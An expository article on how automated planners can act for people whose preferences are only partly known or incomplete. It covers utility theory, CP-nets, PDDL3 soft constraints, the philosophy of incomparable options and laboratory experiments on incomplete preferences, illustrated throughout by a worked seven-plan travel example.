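# Planning for people whose preferences are only partly known

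## What a planner does not know about the person it serves

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing a course of action. A planner is a system that does this for someone, for example to book a trip, route trucks or schedule a spacecraft's work. People rarely give a planner a complete description of the task and what they want from it, though much research has assumed that they do. They leave things out, have not thought about some of the choices ahead, and hold some false beliefs about the task. Planning with partial preferences is the study of what a planner can still do well under these conditions.

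### Inputs and outputs

*Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) describes a classical planning problem with five parts: a set of true-or-false facts, a set of actions, an initial state, a goal and a cost. A state assigns true or false to every fact, for example that a traveller is in Lyon, has a rail ticket and has no hotel. An action has preconditions and effects. Boarding a train requires a ticket and changes where the traveller is. The planner returns a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds. Many plans may do this, and the cost measures their quality so that one can be chosen.

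Trains run late, so a fixed sequence of actions may not be enough. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and the usual setting for computing one is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, the probabilities of reaching each state after each action, and a reward function r(s, a), which says in numbers how good it is to take action a in state s. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, write the value of a state s under a policy π as

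V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Value is the current reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state under the policy. The best policy has the highest expected value from the start.

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the planner has to act on incomplete observations of the state. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that shop or book travel, treats the work of agent and user as a POMDP. The agent sees part of the environment and learns the user's preferences, which determine how good the outcome is, only from the user's messages.

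A person's preference relation, the ordering "at least as good as" over outcomes or plans, underlies costs and rewards. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2011) requires this relation to be transitive, so a person who finds p at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, must find p at least as good as r. The paper does not require the relation to rank every pair. Two plans are equally good if each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable if neither is. A utility function expresses how good outcomes are in numbers, and a reward function does so step by step. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a single utility function cannot represent two plans as incomparable.

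### Seven plans and one unknown weight

Nguyen and colleagues give an example small enough to follow by hand. Seven plans reach the same goal and differ in time and cost. The person wants to keep down the burden

w × time + (1 − w) × cost

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. A high w means that time matters a great deal to her. The planner has the formula and the table, and does not have w.

| Plan | Time | Cost | Smallest burden when |
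|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 4 | 25 | w is above 10/13 |
| p2 | 6 | 22 | never |
| p3 | 7 | 15 | w is between 2/3 and 10/13 |
| p4 | 8 | 20 | never |
| p5 | 10 | 12 | never |
| p6 | 11 | 14 | never |
| p7 | 12 | 5 | w is below 2/3 |

The breakpoints come from comparing neighbouring plans. Going from p7 to p3 saves 5 units of time and adds 10 units of cost, so the two plans are equally good when 5w = 10(1 − w), which gives w = 2/3. At that weight, a unit of time matters twice as much as a unit of cost. Going from p3 to p1 saves only 3 units of time for another 10 units of cost, so these plans are equally good when 3w = 10(1 − w), which gives w = 10/13, or about 0.77.

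The planner can rule out p4 and p6, because p3 is faster and cheaper than p4, and p5 is faster and cheaper than p6. The other five plans are undominated, meaning that no other plan is at least as good in both respects and better in one. But p2 and p5 are never best, because for any value of w, either p1 or p3 has a smaller burden than p2, and either p3 or p7 has a smaller burden than p5. This result depends on the burden formula. A traveller who wants the fastest trip within a firm budget of 12 should take p5, and no value of w represents her preferences.

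The feasible set is the set of all utility functions consistent with what the planner has heard or seen. In the example it contains one function for each w from 0 to 1.

### Three gaps

A planner can lack w for more than one reason. In the simplest case, an unknown preference, the person has a settled weight, say 0.7, but has not mentioned it. The planner can ask, infer the weight from her earlier choices, or offer her several plans to choose from. If none of this is possible, it can still choose cautiously, for instance by minimax regret, the rule that keeps the largest possible loss small. In *AcCoRD*, for example, a user wants running shoes but does not give a size until the agent asks.

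But the person may have no such weight. Suppose she has never had to trade time against money on a trip like this one, looks at p3 and p7, and finds neither at least as good as the other. Her preference is incomplete, so there is no value of w for her to report. Sometimes the preference forms once she sees what is on offer. In another *AcCoRD* case, the user does not know that running shoes can have carbon-fibre plates and starts to want them only when the agent mentions a shoe that has them, so asking beforehand would not have revealed the preference. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Kim et al., 2026) reports a similar result with simulated users whose intentions form as a model shows them options. Asking failed when the users did not yet know what they wanted. In such cases the planner can show concrete options instead, but a person who has seen them all may still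 find two plans incomparable. More questions do not help then, and the planner needs a way of choosing that does not assume she ranks one plan above the other.

Older planners handled both cases with one simple rule, which Kambhampati (2011), a planning researcher at Arizona State University, described in a summer-school lecture. If the user states no preferences, the planner treats her as indifferent and accepts any single feasible plan. It could therefore give p4 to a traveller who has said nothing, even though p3 is better on both counts. Silence is poor evidence of indifference, because people also say nothing about preferences they forgot to mention or things they have never considered.

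The remaining gap concerns beliefs. Suppose the planner knows that w is 0.7, has nothing left to learn about the person's preferences, and correctly chooses p3. She still rejects it because she thinks there is a connection as fast as p1 at the price of p7. In the terms of *Expectation-Aware Planning*, she judges the plan by her own model of the task, which may differ from the planner's in the actions available, the initial state or the goal. A difference in the goal is a case of the first gap. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) describes two remedies. The planner can produce a plan closer to what she expects, or it can explain its own plan, changing her model until that plan compares well with the best one she can see. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls the second remedy model reconciliation and defines an explanation as an update to the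 person's model that makes the planner's best plan also the best plan in her model.

That definition suits cases where the planner has the facts right, but the planner may be wrong. Kambhampati and Talamadupula (2015), in *Human-in-the-Loop Planning & Decision Support*, note that knowledge of what actions do is often split between the person and the planner. The traveller may know of a connection missing from the planner's data, and in that case the planner's model needs correcting.

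The gaps also occur together. Some *AcCoRD* users want a colour that is out of stock. The agent has to find out which colour they want, notice that it cannot supply it, tell them, and settle on an alternative. The first step deals with an unknown preference and the others with a mistaken belief about what is available.

Any of these gaps may lead a person to turn down a plan, so it matters that the planner tells them apart. If it treats the rejection of p3 as evidence about w when the cause was a wrong belief about fares, it will shift its estimate of w and may serve her worse on the next trip. If it keeps asking about a weight she does not have, she may still give an answer, but there is little reason to rely on it.

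### Why people do not write everything down

Regan and Boutilier explain why a person's preferences, which an MDP represents as rewards, are harder to specify fully at the start than the rest of the MDP. In many applications, how the world responds to actions is fairly stable, and a system can learn it from data. But rewards differ from one user to the next, and outside special settings nobody can observe them directly. Somebody has to state them, which is difficult for three reasons.

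A planner has to represent preferences as numbers. Most travellers can say that a short trip matters more to them than a cheap one, but few can say that it matters 2.3 times as much. Decision analysts have long found that people struggle to put exact figures on the strength of their preferences. In the seven-plan example, the only number needed is w. A rough estimate is often enough, because p7 is the best plan for any w below 2/3, but the best plan changes twice between w = 0.6 and w = 0.8.

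The planner also needs a reward for every action in every state. Regan and Boutilier built a small problem in which a system divides three units of computing resource between two servers, each with three levels of demand. Even this problem has 90 states and 10 actions, so it has 900 state-action pairs, each with its own reward. Models that build the reward from a few attributes reduce the work somewhat.

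A person may also honestly report long-term value when the planner needs immediate reward. A traveller asked how good it is to be at a large hub airport may say that it is quite good, because so many flights leave from there. The value equation already includes those flights in the hub's long-term value. If the planner uses her answer as r(s, a), it will count the flights twice and send her through the hub more often than she would like.

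In the same paper's server problem, Regan and Boutilier used yes-or-no questions about bounds on single rewards, and chose questions likely to affect the decision. The loss fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which on average covered only about 12% of the 900 pairs. A planner can therefore do well with most of the reward function unspecified. However, the answers came from a simulated user who had a fixed reward function and made no errors, so the result applies to preferences the planner doesn't know, but hardly at all to people who have yet to make up their minds.

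People planning trips often don't know all their preferences in advance. For *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine travel agents, whose experience ranged from two to more than forty years. Travellers' constraints and preferences emerged and shifted during planning, as they looked at information and weighed trade-offs. The travellers also tried two AI tools, Gemini and Tripadvisor, which often produced an itinerary too quickly and responded only to stated needs, so the plans were generic. The travel agents asked probing questions, pointed out ambiguities and helped clients work through conflicts. The sample is small. The tools date from the summer of 2024, so the findings about them may well be out of date, but the account of how preferences emerge does not depend on them.

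### Model-lite planning

Planning researchers spent many years making planners faster. According to Kambhampati's lecture, planners once needed minutes to produce a plan of six to ten actions, but by 2011 they could produce one of a hundred actions in seconds. These planners needed a complete domain model, a full description of the task and of what each action requires and does. Kambhampati (2007), in *Model-Lite Planning for the Web Age Masses*, argued that in many applications the first bottleneck is getting a domain model at all, and that the labour of writing one makes the technology unusable. He called for "model-lite" planning, which would require less of the modeller, even if the planner could then do less. Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*, still describe building planning models as tedious and prone to error, even for experts.

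Kambhampati's 2011 lecture described how the assumptions of standard planning can fail when people are involved. The standard approach assumed complete descriptions of actions and fully specified preferences, but the people who write the descriptions make mistakes, and users are indecisive. It also assumed that every object in the world is known in advance and that planning happens once, but new objects turn up and people keep revising. Kambhampati still supported detailed models where they are worth the effort, such as for a Mars rover, which he said nobody should launch without the best model available. He defined an incomplete model as one with too little knowledge to verify that a plan is correct or optimal.

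Incomplete preferences seem to be the most common of these gaps. Kambhampati and Talamadupula judged that preferences are incomplete "most of the time" and the description of actions "sometimes". Preferences were incomplete in all four applications they compared (crowdsourced planning, human-robot teams, a robot that keeps out of a person's way, and NASA's MAPGEN), while action models were complete in two. Four hand-picked systems are weak evidence of how common each gap is, but the pattern is unsurprising, since engineers can test what an action does and have no comparable test for what a person wants.

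Nguyen (2014), in *Planning with Incomplete User Preferences and Domain Models*, points out that when preferences are complete the solution is simply the best plan, but when they are incomplete it is unclear what would count as a reasonable solution. He allows that some cases are easy, such as a passenger flying between two nearby cities who very likely cares only about the fare. In other cases, the answer depends largely on how much information is missing. Kambhampati separated preferences that are partly known from those that are wholly unknown. The preferences in the seven-plan example are partly known, because the planner has been told that only time and cost matter and lacks one number. A planner with no such information has to allow that the traveller cares about the airline, the airport or the hour of arrival. Even p4 may then be the plan she wants, for a reason that does not appear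 in the table.

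## Ways to write down a partial preference

In the seven-plan example, only one number in the traveller's preferences was unknown. Planners usually have less precise information, such as a few comparisons, a rule of thumb, or a list of things the person would rather avoid. How a planner records this information determines what it can infer later. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish quantitative preference languages, which give every plan a number, from qualitative ones, in which lay users find it easier to state their preferences.

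### Partial orders

The simplest record is a list of comparisons. For some pairs of plans, the person says that one is at least as good as the other, and the planner can infer further comparisons by transitivity. The planner can draw the result as a Hasse diagram, with equally good plans grouped together, better groups placed higher, and a line from each group to the groups directly above it.

If the traveller has said only that she likes shorter and cheaper trips, the diagram for the seven plans has two lines, one from p4 up to p3 and one from p6 up to p5. The other 19 of the 21 pairs have no ranking. The five undominated plans have no lines going up from them. A plan in a higher layer is not necessarily preferred to one in a lower layer. For example, p7 is in the top layer and p4 is in the layer below, but the diagram does not rank them because p7 is slower than p4.

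Listing comparisons works for seven plans, but a hundred plans have 4,950 pairs, and most planning problems have far more than a hundred plans. The diagram also does not show how strong a preference is. It shows that p3 is better than p4 but not by how much, so it cannot be used to determine whether p4 for certain is better than a 90% chance of p3 and a 10% chance of missing the trip.

A pair of options may also lack a ranking because a fact about them is missing. Huelsman (2024), in *Preference Reasoning Under Partial Alternatives*, studies choices where the preferences are complete but the descriptions of the options are not, as with second-hand cameras whose sellers leave out details. One option necessarily dominates another if it is better under every way of filling in the missing details, and possibly dominates it if it is better under at least one. If the cost of p4 were missing from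 the table, p3 would possibly, but not necessarily, dominate p4. The planner should then look up the fare, because the missing information is a fact about p4, not one of the traveller's preferences.

### Preferences with other things equal

A trip has many features, and just ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 possible trips. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011; first appeared in 2004) proposes recording preferences one feature at a time, in a conditional preference network, or CP-net. In a CP-net, "I prefer the train" means that the speaker prefers a train journey to a flight when the two trips are alike in all other ways. This is usually what people mean when they say it, since they rarely mean that every train journey is better than every flight.

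For each feature, the person names the other features, called its parents, that affect her preference about it. She then ranks the feature's values for each combination of its parents' values. With ten yes-or-no features and at most two parents each, she gives at most 40 short rankings.

A trip might have two features, the means of transport and the time of departure. Suppose the traveller prefers the train to the plane and the morning to the evening, and neither preference depends on the other feature. The morning train is then the best trip and the evening flight is the worst. But the evening train and the morning flight differ in both features, so if the morning train is full, her stated preferences don't determine which of the two the planner should book.

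Now suppose that she still prefers the morning if she takes a train, but prefers the evening if she has to fly. The four trips then fall into a single order: morning train, evening train, evening flight, morning flight. The evening train is better than the morning flight because moving the flight to the evening is an improvement, and so is then replacing the evening flight with the evening train. Boutilier and colleagues prove that, in a network without cycles, the statements imply that one outcome is better than another exactly when a chain of such improvements, each changing one feature, leads from the worse to the better.

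Under this order, getting the transport wrong is worse than getting the hour wrong only because transport is the parent, a side effect the paper calls somewhat surprising. The traveller never said this outright. If she disagrees with it, at least one of her statements was too strong.

Finding the best outcome in an acyclic CP-net is easy. The planner goes through the features once, parents before children, and gives each its best value. This also works if some values are fixed, for example because she has to fly. It may not work when only certain combinations are available, because the planner then has to compare the trips that remain. Comparison is fast for some networks, such as those whose features have two values each and form a tree, where the time grows with the square of the number of features. But the problem is NP-complete for networks in which at most one directed path joins any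 two features, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as such networks grow. For networks that may contain cycles, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* that comparison is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning. Their proofs build on planning problems, since changing a feature works like an action and a chain of changes like a plan. Sorting the trips so that none stands below a worse one is easier, and a planner can do it quickly for acyclic networks.

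A CP-net cannot express a trade-off such as an hour saved for 30 euros. Some simple preferences also lead to contradictions. Suppose the traveller does not mind whether her meeting is in Lyon or Turin, but wants a hotel in the same city. If the meeting is the parent of the hotel, a Lyon meeting with a Lyon hotel is better than a Lyon meeting with a Turin hotel. The latter is as good as a Turin meeting with a Turin hotel, which is better than a Turin meeting with a Lyon hotel. But a Turin meeting with a Lyon hotel is as good as a Lyon meeting with a Lyon hotel, which would therefore have to be better than itself. One remedy is to treat meeting and hotel as a single feature with four values.

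Boutilier and colleagues define the meaning of a network by the complete rankings that agree with it. If the network leaves two trips unranked, some of these rankings place one trip higher and some place the other higher. On this account, the person has a complete ranking, but the network doesn't contain enough information to determine it.

### Preferences about how a plan unfolds

CP-nets rank outcomes, but a traveller may also care about the course of the trip, such as never changing trains at night. Researchers usually write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) describes a version that lets the user attach constraints and preferences to the structure of the plan. The 2006 International Planning Competition used PDDL3, and its organisers define a soft goal as a desired goal that a valid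 plan need not achieve. PDDL3 also has constraints on the whole sequence of states. *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (2017) analyses ten kinds, for example that a fact must hold always, at some time, or before another fact does.

The person has to write each wish as a formula and, if some wishes matter more than others, give each one a number. In an example on Planning.wiki, a reference site for planning languages, a plan gets a penalty of 10 if it does not visit London before Glasgow and 5 if the lorry does not end at the depot. The planner adds up the penalties and looks for the plan with the lowest total. These numbers may imply preferences the person did not intend. If she has several lorries and the penalty applies to each, two lorries away from the depot are exactly as bad as not visiting London before Glasgow.

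A PDDL3 user can leave a wish out, but once she includes two wishes in the total, she cannot say that she is unable to rank them. The competition version also limits the wishes she can express by restricting how deeply she can nest certain structures, to keep the problems manageable (Gerevini and Long, 2005, *BNF Description of PDDL3.0*).

Planners still use soft preferences of this kind. *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (2026) describes a planner that orders system updates and supports one type of preference, that one update should come before another. If a plan applies them in the wrong order, the planner must add a penalty before it can extend the plan. The paper assumes that the plan with the lowest total penalty satisfies the most preferences. That is true if all preferences matter equally, but the operator may never have said that they do.

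In LPP, a language that Bienvenu and colleagues introduced in 2006, the person instead writes statements. Nguyen and colleagues describe these as formulas in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually", and the person can combine them in different ways. One way, which needs no numbers and is not specific to LPP, is to rank the features by importance and compare options on the most important feature where they differ. Huelsman shows that comparison under this lexicographic rule is fast even when some facts about the options are missing. But the rule allows no trade-offs. If the traveller ranks time first, she gets p1 at a cost of 25, however much she could save by going slightly slower. If she ranks cost first, she gets p7, and neither order gives her p3. Another formalism, preference automata, can describe how a plan unfolds and still leave some pairs incomparable.

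### Linear constraints on rewards

A planner can also work with numbers without knowing them exactly. Regan and Boutilier collect all the rewards of an MDP in one long list r, with an entry for each action in each state, and describe the feasible set by

C r ≤ d

Each row of the matrix C, together with the matching entry of d, defines one linear inequality that the rewards have to satisfy. The inequalities can come from bounds that the user or an expert gives at the start, from answers to questions, or from the user's behaviour, on the assumption that she chose well.

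In the seven-plan example, r contains only the weight w. Suppose the traveller says that a unit of time matters at least as much to her as a unit of cost, and that she finds p3 at least as good as p1. Her first statement means that w is at least 1/2. Her second means that w is at most 10/13, the weight at which the two plans are equally good. In the form C r ≤ d, the two constraints are

−w ≤ −1/2
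13w ≤ 10

so w lies between 0.5 and about 0.77. For every weight in this range, p3 is at least as good as p1, p2, p4, p5 and p6. p7 is better than p3 below 2/3 and worse above it, so the constraints do not rank these two. Two rough statements have reduced seven plans to two.

The planner can make such comparisons by checking only the two ends of the range of weights, because burdens are linear in w. The same idea works for a full MDP, because a policy's expected value is also linear in the rewards. It is the sum of all the rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy collects it, with later visits counting for less. To find out whether one policy is at least as good as another for every feasible reward function, the planner minimises the first policy's value minus the second's over the feasible set. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

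The constraints must all hold at once, so the feasible set has no gaps. If w = 0.2 and w = 0.9 are both feasible, so is every value in between, and the traveller cannot convey that time matters to her either a great deal or hardly at all. If she misspeaks once, the planner may permanently exclude her true weight. The set also does not show which weights are likely.

A planner can instead list the preferences a person might have. *Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning* (Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick, 2021) describes the possible users of a robot tour guide by attributes such as whether they like the outdoors, educational sights and social activities. Three yes-or-no attributes give eight types of user, each with its own utility function. Such a list can leave out some users' preferences. The paper scores a plan by adding up its utility minus its costs over all the types,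 with equal weight on each. Dividing this sum by eight gives the plan's expected net benefit if all types are equally likely, so the method in effect already uses probabilities.

### Probabilities over weights

Nguyen and colleagues represent partial knowledge of the traveller's preferences with an explicit probability distribution h(w) over the weights, and suggest a uniform one if the planner has no information. The traveller only has to say which features she cares about, and the planner can later update the distribution from her answers or behaviour.

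If the weight is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, p7 has a 67% probability of being the best plan, p1 23% and p3 10%. The average weight is 1/2, so the expected burdens are 8.5 for p7, 11 for p3 and 14.5 for p1. Every plan has an expected burden, so the planner can always choose between them.

But the result of using a uniform distribution depends on the scale the planner chooses. Suppose the planner knows only that the traveller would accept at most five extra units of cost to save one unit of time, so w is at most 5/6. If the planner spreads its probability evenly over w, p7 has an 80% probability of being the best plan. The planner could instead spread its probability evenly over the number of units of cost she would accept to save a unit of time, from 0 to 5. p7 is best whenever this number is below 2, so the probability is now 40%, even though the planner knows the same thing in both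 cases. A feasible set contains the same preferences on either scale, but without probabilities the planner can't compute an expected burden.

### The expected multi-utility theorem

The feasible set from 0.5 to 0.77 ranked some pairs of plans but not others, as an incomplete preference does. Decision theorists have asked whether, conversely, every reasonable incomplete preference can be represented by a set of utility functions. Their results concern lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A policy leads to a lottery whenever trains may run late.

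In standard expected utility theory, a person whose preference over lotteries is complete and meets a few other conditions ranks them by the expected value of a single utility function. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, drop completeness and obtain a set U of utility functions, such that for any lotteries x and y

x is at least as good as y exactly when E[u(x)] ≥ E[u(y)] for every u in U

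where E[u(x)] is the expected utility of x under u. If the functions in U disagree, the lotteries are incomparable.

The remaining conditions require that each lottery be at least as good as itself and that the preference be transitive. The preference must also satisfy independence, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change how they compare. If p3 is at least as good as p4, then a coin toss between p3 and staying at home must be at least as good as a coin toss between p4 and staying at home. Continuity requires that a comparison that holds all along a converging sequence of lotteries also holds in the limit. The outcomes must form a compact metric space, a condition that any finite list of outcomes meets.

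The proof is easiest to follow with finitely many outcomes. A lottery is then a list of probabilities, and x − y is the change in each outcome's probability when x replaces y. By independence, whether x is at least as good as y depends only on the direction of this difference. The directions for which x is at least as good as y, together with zero, form a convex cone, because transitivity and independence ensure that combining two of them gives another. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. For any direction outside such a cone, there is a flat surface through the origin with the cone on one side and the direction strictly on the other. Each of these surfaces corresponds to a utility function, with one number per outcome, and together these functions make up U. If the preference is complete and not entirely indifferent, the cone fills half the space, and one function is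 enough.

The set U is unique only in a limited sense, because different sets can produce the same cone. For example, adding a weighted average of functions already in U does not change any comparison.

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Aumann had already developed a theory of this kind with a single utility function. In his theory, a better lottery always has a higher expected utility, but the converse need not hold. For example, with w = 1/2, the burden formula respects every comparison in the Hasse diagram, but it also ranks p7 above p3, a pair the diagram leaves unranked.

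People may also hesitate because they are unsure how likely events are. In 1986, Truman Bewley proposed a model with one utility function and a set of probability distributions, in which one option is better than another only if it has higher expected utility under every distribution. A traveller may know exactly how much she minds being late but still be unable to compare train and plane, because she has no idea how likely a strike is. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls this "indecisiveness in beliefs" and contrasts it with "indecisiveness in tastes", which a set of utility functions represents. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau allows both and represents a preference by a set of pairs, each with a probability distribution and a utility function. This requires a stronger assumption that the value of an outcome does not depend on the circumstances in which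 it occurs.

### Ignorance or incomparability

The same set U can describe two different situations. If the traveller has a complete preference that the planner does not know, one function in U is hers and the planner has not yet ruled out the others. CP-nets and the feasible sets of Regan and Boutilier are meant for this case. If her preference is incomplete, as in the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, the whole set represents her preference, and the planner may have nothing more to learn about it. The mathematics fits both cases, so whether people find options incomparable is a question for experiments.

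The difference affects what the planner should conclude. Let U contain only two functions, one that counts only time and one that counts only cost. If U describes the planner's ignorance, the traveller wants either the fastest trip or the cheapest, so her favourite is p1 or p7 and certainly not p3. If U describes an incomplete preference, one plan is at least as good as another when it is at least as fast and at least as cheap. Adding the functions for all the weights between 0 and 1 would not change any comparison. None of the seven plans is better for her than p3, so p3 is as defensible a choice as p1 or p7.

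A probability distribution over U makes sense only if U describes ignorance of the traveller's preference. The planner can then assign a 70% probability to her caring mainly about cost, and her answers can show whether she does. If her preference is incomplete, none of the functions is the true one, so there is no true function to be uncertain about. A planner that computes an expected burden anyway may rank p7 above p3, a preference she does not have. It could still weight the functions to reach a compromise, but somebody has to choose the weights, and the traveller's answers cannot prove them right or wrong.

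The two situations can also occur together, when the planner does not know how incomplete her preference is. It might assign a 60% probability to her having a settled weight of 0.7, and a 40% probability to her being unable to compare plans whose order changes between w = 0.5 and w = 0.77. The probabilities then apply to sets of utility functions, and the set for the settled weight has only one member.

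## When the person has no preference to discover

A traveller who hesitates between p3 and p7 may have a preference she has not worked out yet, or she may have none. Philosophers have argued that people sometimes have no preference, and economists have looked for such cases in experiments.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose the traveller accepts every weight from 0.6 to 0.8 as a fair statement of how much time matters to her. At w = 0.6, the burden is 10.2 for p3 and 9.2 for p7, so p7 is better. At w = 0.8, it is 8.6 for p3 and 10.6 for p7, so p3 is better. When she looks at the two plans, she prefers neither.

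She might find p3 and p7 equally good. To check, the planner can cut the cost of p3 from 15 to 14.5. She prefers the discounted p3 to the original because it takes the same time and costs less. If she had found the original p3 and p7 equally good, transitivity would require her to prefer the discounted p3 to p7. But at w = 0.6 the discounted p3 still has a burden of 10.0, which is worse than p7, and at w = 0.8 it is still better, so she cannot rank this pair either. The original plans were therefore not equally good for her, and since she preferred neither, they are incomparable. Wang (2025) calls this the small improvement test in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, citing 1980s books by the philosophers Derek Parfit and Joseph Raz. But for a traveller with a settled weight of 2/3, the two original plans are equally good, so any discount on p3 makes her choose it.

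A large enough improvement to p3 does make her prefer it. If p3 costs less than 12.5, it has a smaller burden than p7 at every weight from 0.6 to 0.8, while p7 is better at all of those weights if p3 costs more than 25. Her preference is incomplete at costs in between.

The argument assumes that being equally good is transitive, which can fail for someone who does not notice small differences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe a person with a single utility function who cannot tell two options apart when their utilities are close. With a weight of 0.7, the burdens are 9.4 for p3, 9.25 for the discounted p3 and 9.9 for p7. If she cannot feel a difference smaller than 1, she will hesitate between p3 and p7 both before and after the discount, even though her preference is complete.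 Real choices may violate both completeness and transitivity. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports data on choice under uncertainty in which the two fail together, and points out that most theories give up only one.

### Other explanations of the same hesitation

Perhaps the traveller has an exact weight and doesn't know it, a view philosophers call epistemicism. If she knows only that the weight lies between 0.6 and 0.8, taking half a unit off the price of p3 will not remove her doubt. The view leaves ordinary utility theory intact, and it fits the fact that people often learn what they want by trying things. Wang describes it as a minority position. His main example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Wang argues that the choice would stay hard even if the student could predict exactly what each course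 would achieve. This argument is not decisive, because the student could know every consequence and still not know how much each one matters to him.

The philosopher John Broome argues that incomparability is a kind of vagueness. No exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, and perhaps no exact weight separates the trips that are better for her from those that are worse. On one account of vagueness, a statement is true if it holds on every way of making the vague word precise. Here, each weight from 0.6 to 0.8 is one way of making "better" precise. It is then true that one plan is better or that they are equally good, but not true of either plan that it is the better one. This reading fits the inexact ends of her range, since someone who accepts 0.6 would hardly insist that 0.59 is wrong. On a rival account, vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can find, and incomparability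 would then be a form of ignorance.

The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that one option can be better than another, worse, equally good, or on a par with it. In Wang's summary of her theory, options are on a par when the values behind them lie in the same "neighbourhood" but have no fixed rate of exchange. Plans on a par are incomparable in the sense that neither is at least as good as the other, although Chang would say that the person has compared them. Parity explains why a hard choice seems to call for more thought, which would be odd if the options were unrelated. Chang thinks that it is never quite right to pick arbitrarily between options on a par, and that a machine facing such a choice should stop and wait for a person. Wang agrees about the student but sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona.

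A planner doesn't have to settle this debate, but it matters which view is right about a given traveller. If she doesn't yet know her answer, more questions and experience can help her find it. On the other views, she may still make up her mind, but the planner had no existing answer to find.

### Experiments on incomplete preferences

Economists have tested something close to the small-improvement argument in the laboratory. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) gave participants 21 choices between two urns of 100 balls. Drawing a ball of the participant's chosen colour paid 15 euros. The first urn had a known mix, which changed by five balls at a time from all red in the first choice to all black in the last. The second urn had an unknown mix, which a colleague outside the experiment had picked and sealed. Participants could also answer "I am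 indifferent between the two urns", and a fair random device then chose for them.

Someone who values the unknown urn as if it had a single winning probability can give that answer at most once, because each step changes the known urn's winning probability by five percentage points. About half of the participants gave it several times. To rule out carelessness, Cettolin and Riedl ran another experiment with a sure payment in place of the unknown urn, and hardly anyone gave the answer more than once. If participants had been failing to notice small differences, they would probably have repeated the answer there too.

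But some people may have given the answer because they like letting chance pick the urn, which makes them depend less on the unknown mix. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added an experiment to separate the two motives. Among the participants with the unusual pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete and about a third as if they liked randomising. The behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations. If half of all participants show the pattern, only about a quarter of all participants clearly have incomplete preferences.

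Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people say directly that they could not compare two gambles. Their main sample was 639 Americans recruited online. Each gamble paid one amount if a dictionary's word of the day on a future date was a verb and another if it was not. Participants compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles. For each pair, they could rank one gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or say that they did not know how they ranked them. To encourage careful answers, Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm, which ignored every "don't know", would learn from their rankings and then pick a gamble for them in a choice they had never seen.

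In this sample, 39% of people said at least once that they did not know, but only rarely, averaging 3.3 times in 50. Across the whole sample, this answer made up 2.1% of comparisons with one reference gamble and 3.3% with the other.

Several findings suggest that participants did not mean indifference when they gave this answer:

- When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said that they did not know.
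- They tended to report indifference between similar gambles and "don't know" between very different ones. With the more lopsided reference gamble, which paid $14 or $2, the average distance between the payoffs was 5.96 for indifference and 9.20 for "don't know".
- In a further group of 200 people, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs. When a gamble paying $14 or an unknown amount faced one paying $14 or a different unknown amount, 36% said that they did not know. About half did so when the payoffs were complicated formulas.

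The evidence is weaker on whether "don't know" meant ignorance or incomparability. Of those who had used the answer, 75% explained that they didn't know which gamble they preferred, but someone with a hidden, settled preference could also say that. Only 17% said they didn't know how to compare the gambles. The hidden payoffs also left people without facts that a planner can look up.

The experiments point to different sources of incompleteness. Cettolin and Riedl found incomplete preferences when participants did not know the odds. Nielsen and Rigotti found about as much incompleteness when they told people the odds, with 37% saying at least once that they could not rank a pair, and concluded that the main cause is unclear tastes. The methods differ enough that both may be right. A planner can give better information to a traveller who is unsure what delays to expect, but that would not help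 a traveller who is unsure how much a delay matters to her.

### What forced choice does to the data

Most systems that learn preferences show a person two options and record the one she picks. Nielsen and Rigotti gave the same people the same 50 comparisons with and without the answers "exactly the same" and "don't know". Transitivity violations were far more common when people had to pick an option, and indifference and incompleteness explained about a third of them. Even when people had stated a strict preference with the extra answers available, they reversed it 14% of the time when they had to pick.

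Nielsen and Rigotti interpret such reversals as signs that people's preferences are incomplete without their knowing it, and report that 95% of participants had at least one. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone with complete preferences and a 5% chance of slipping on each of 45 choices would have a 90% chance of at least one reversal. Better evidence is that people reversed themselves most on the questions where others most often said they did not know.

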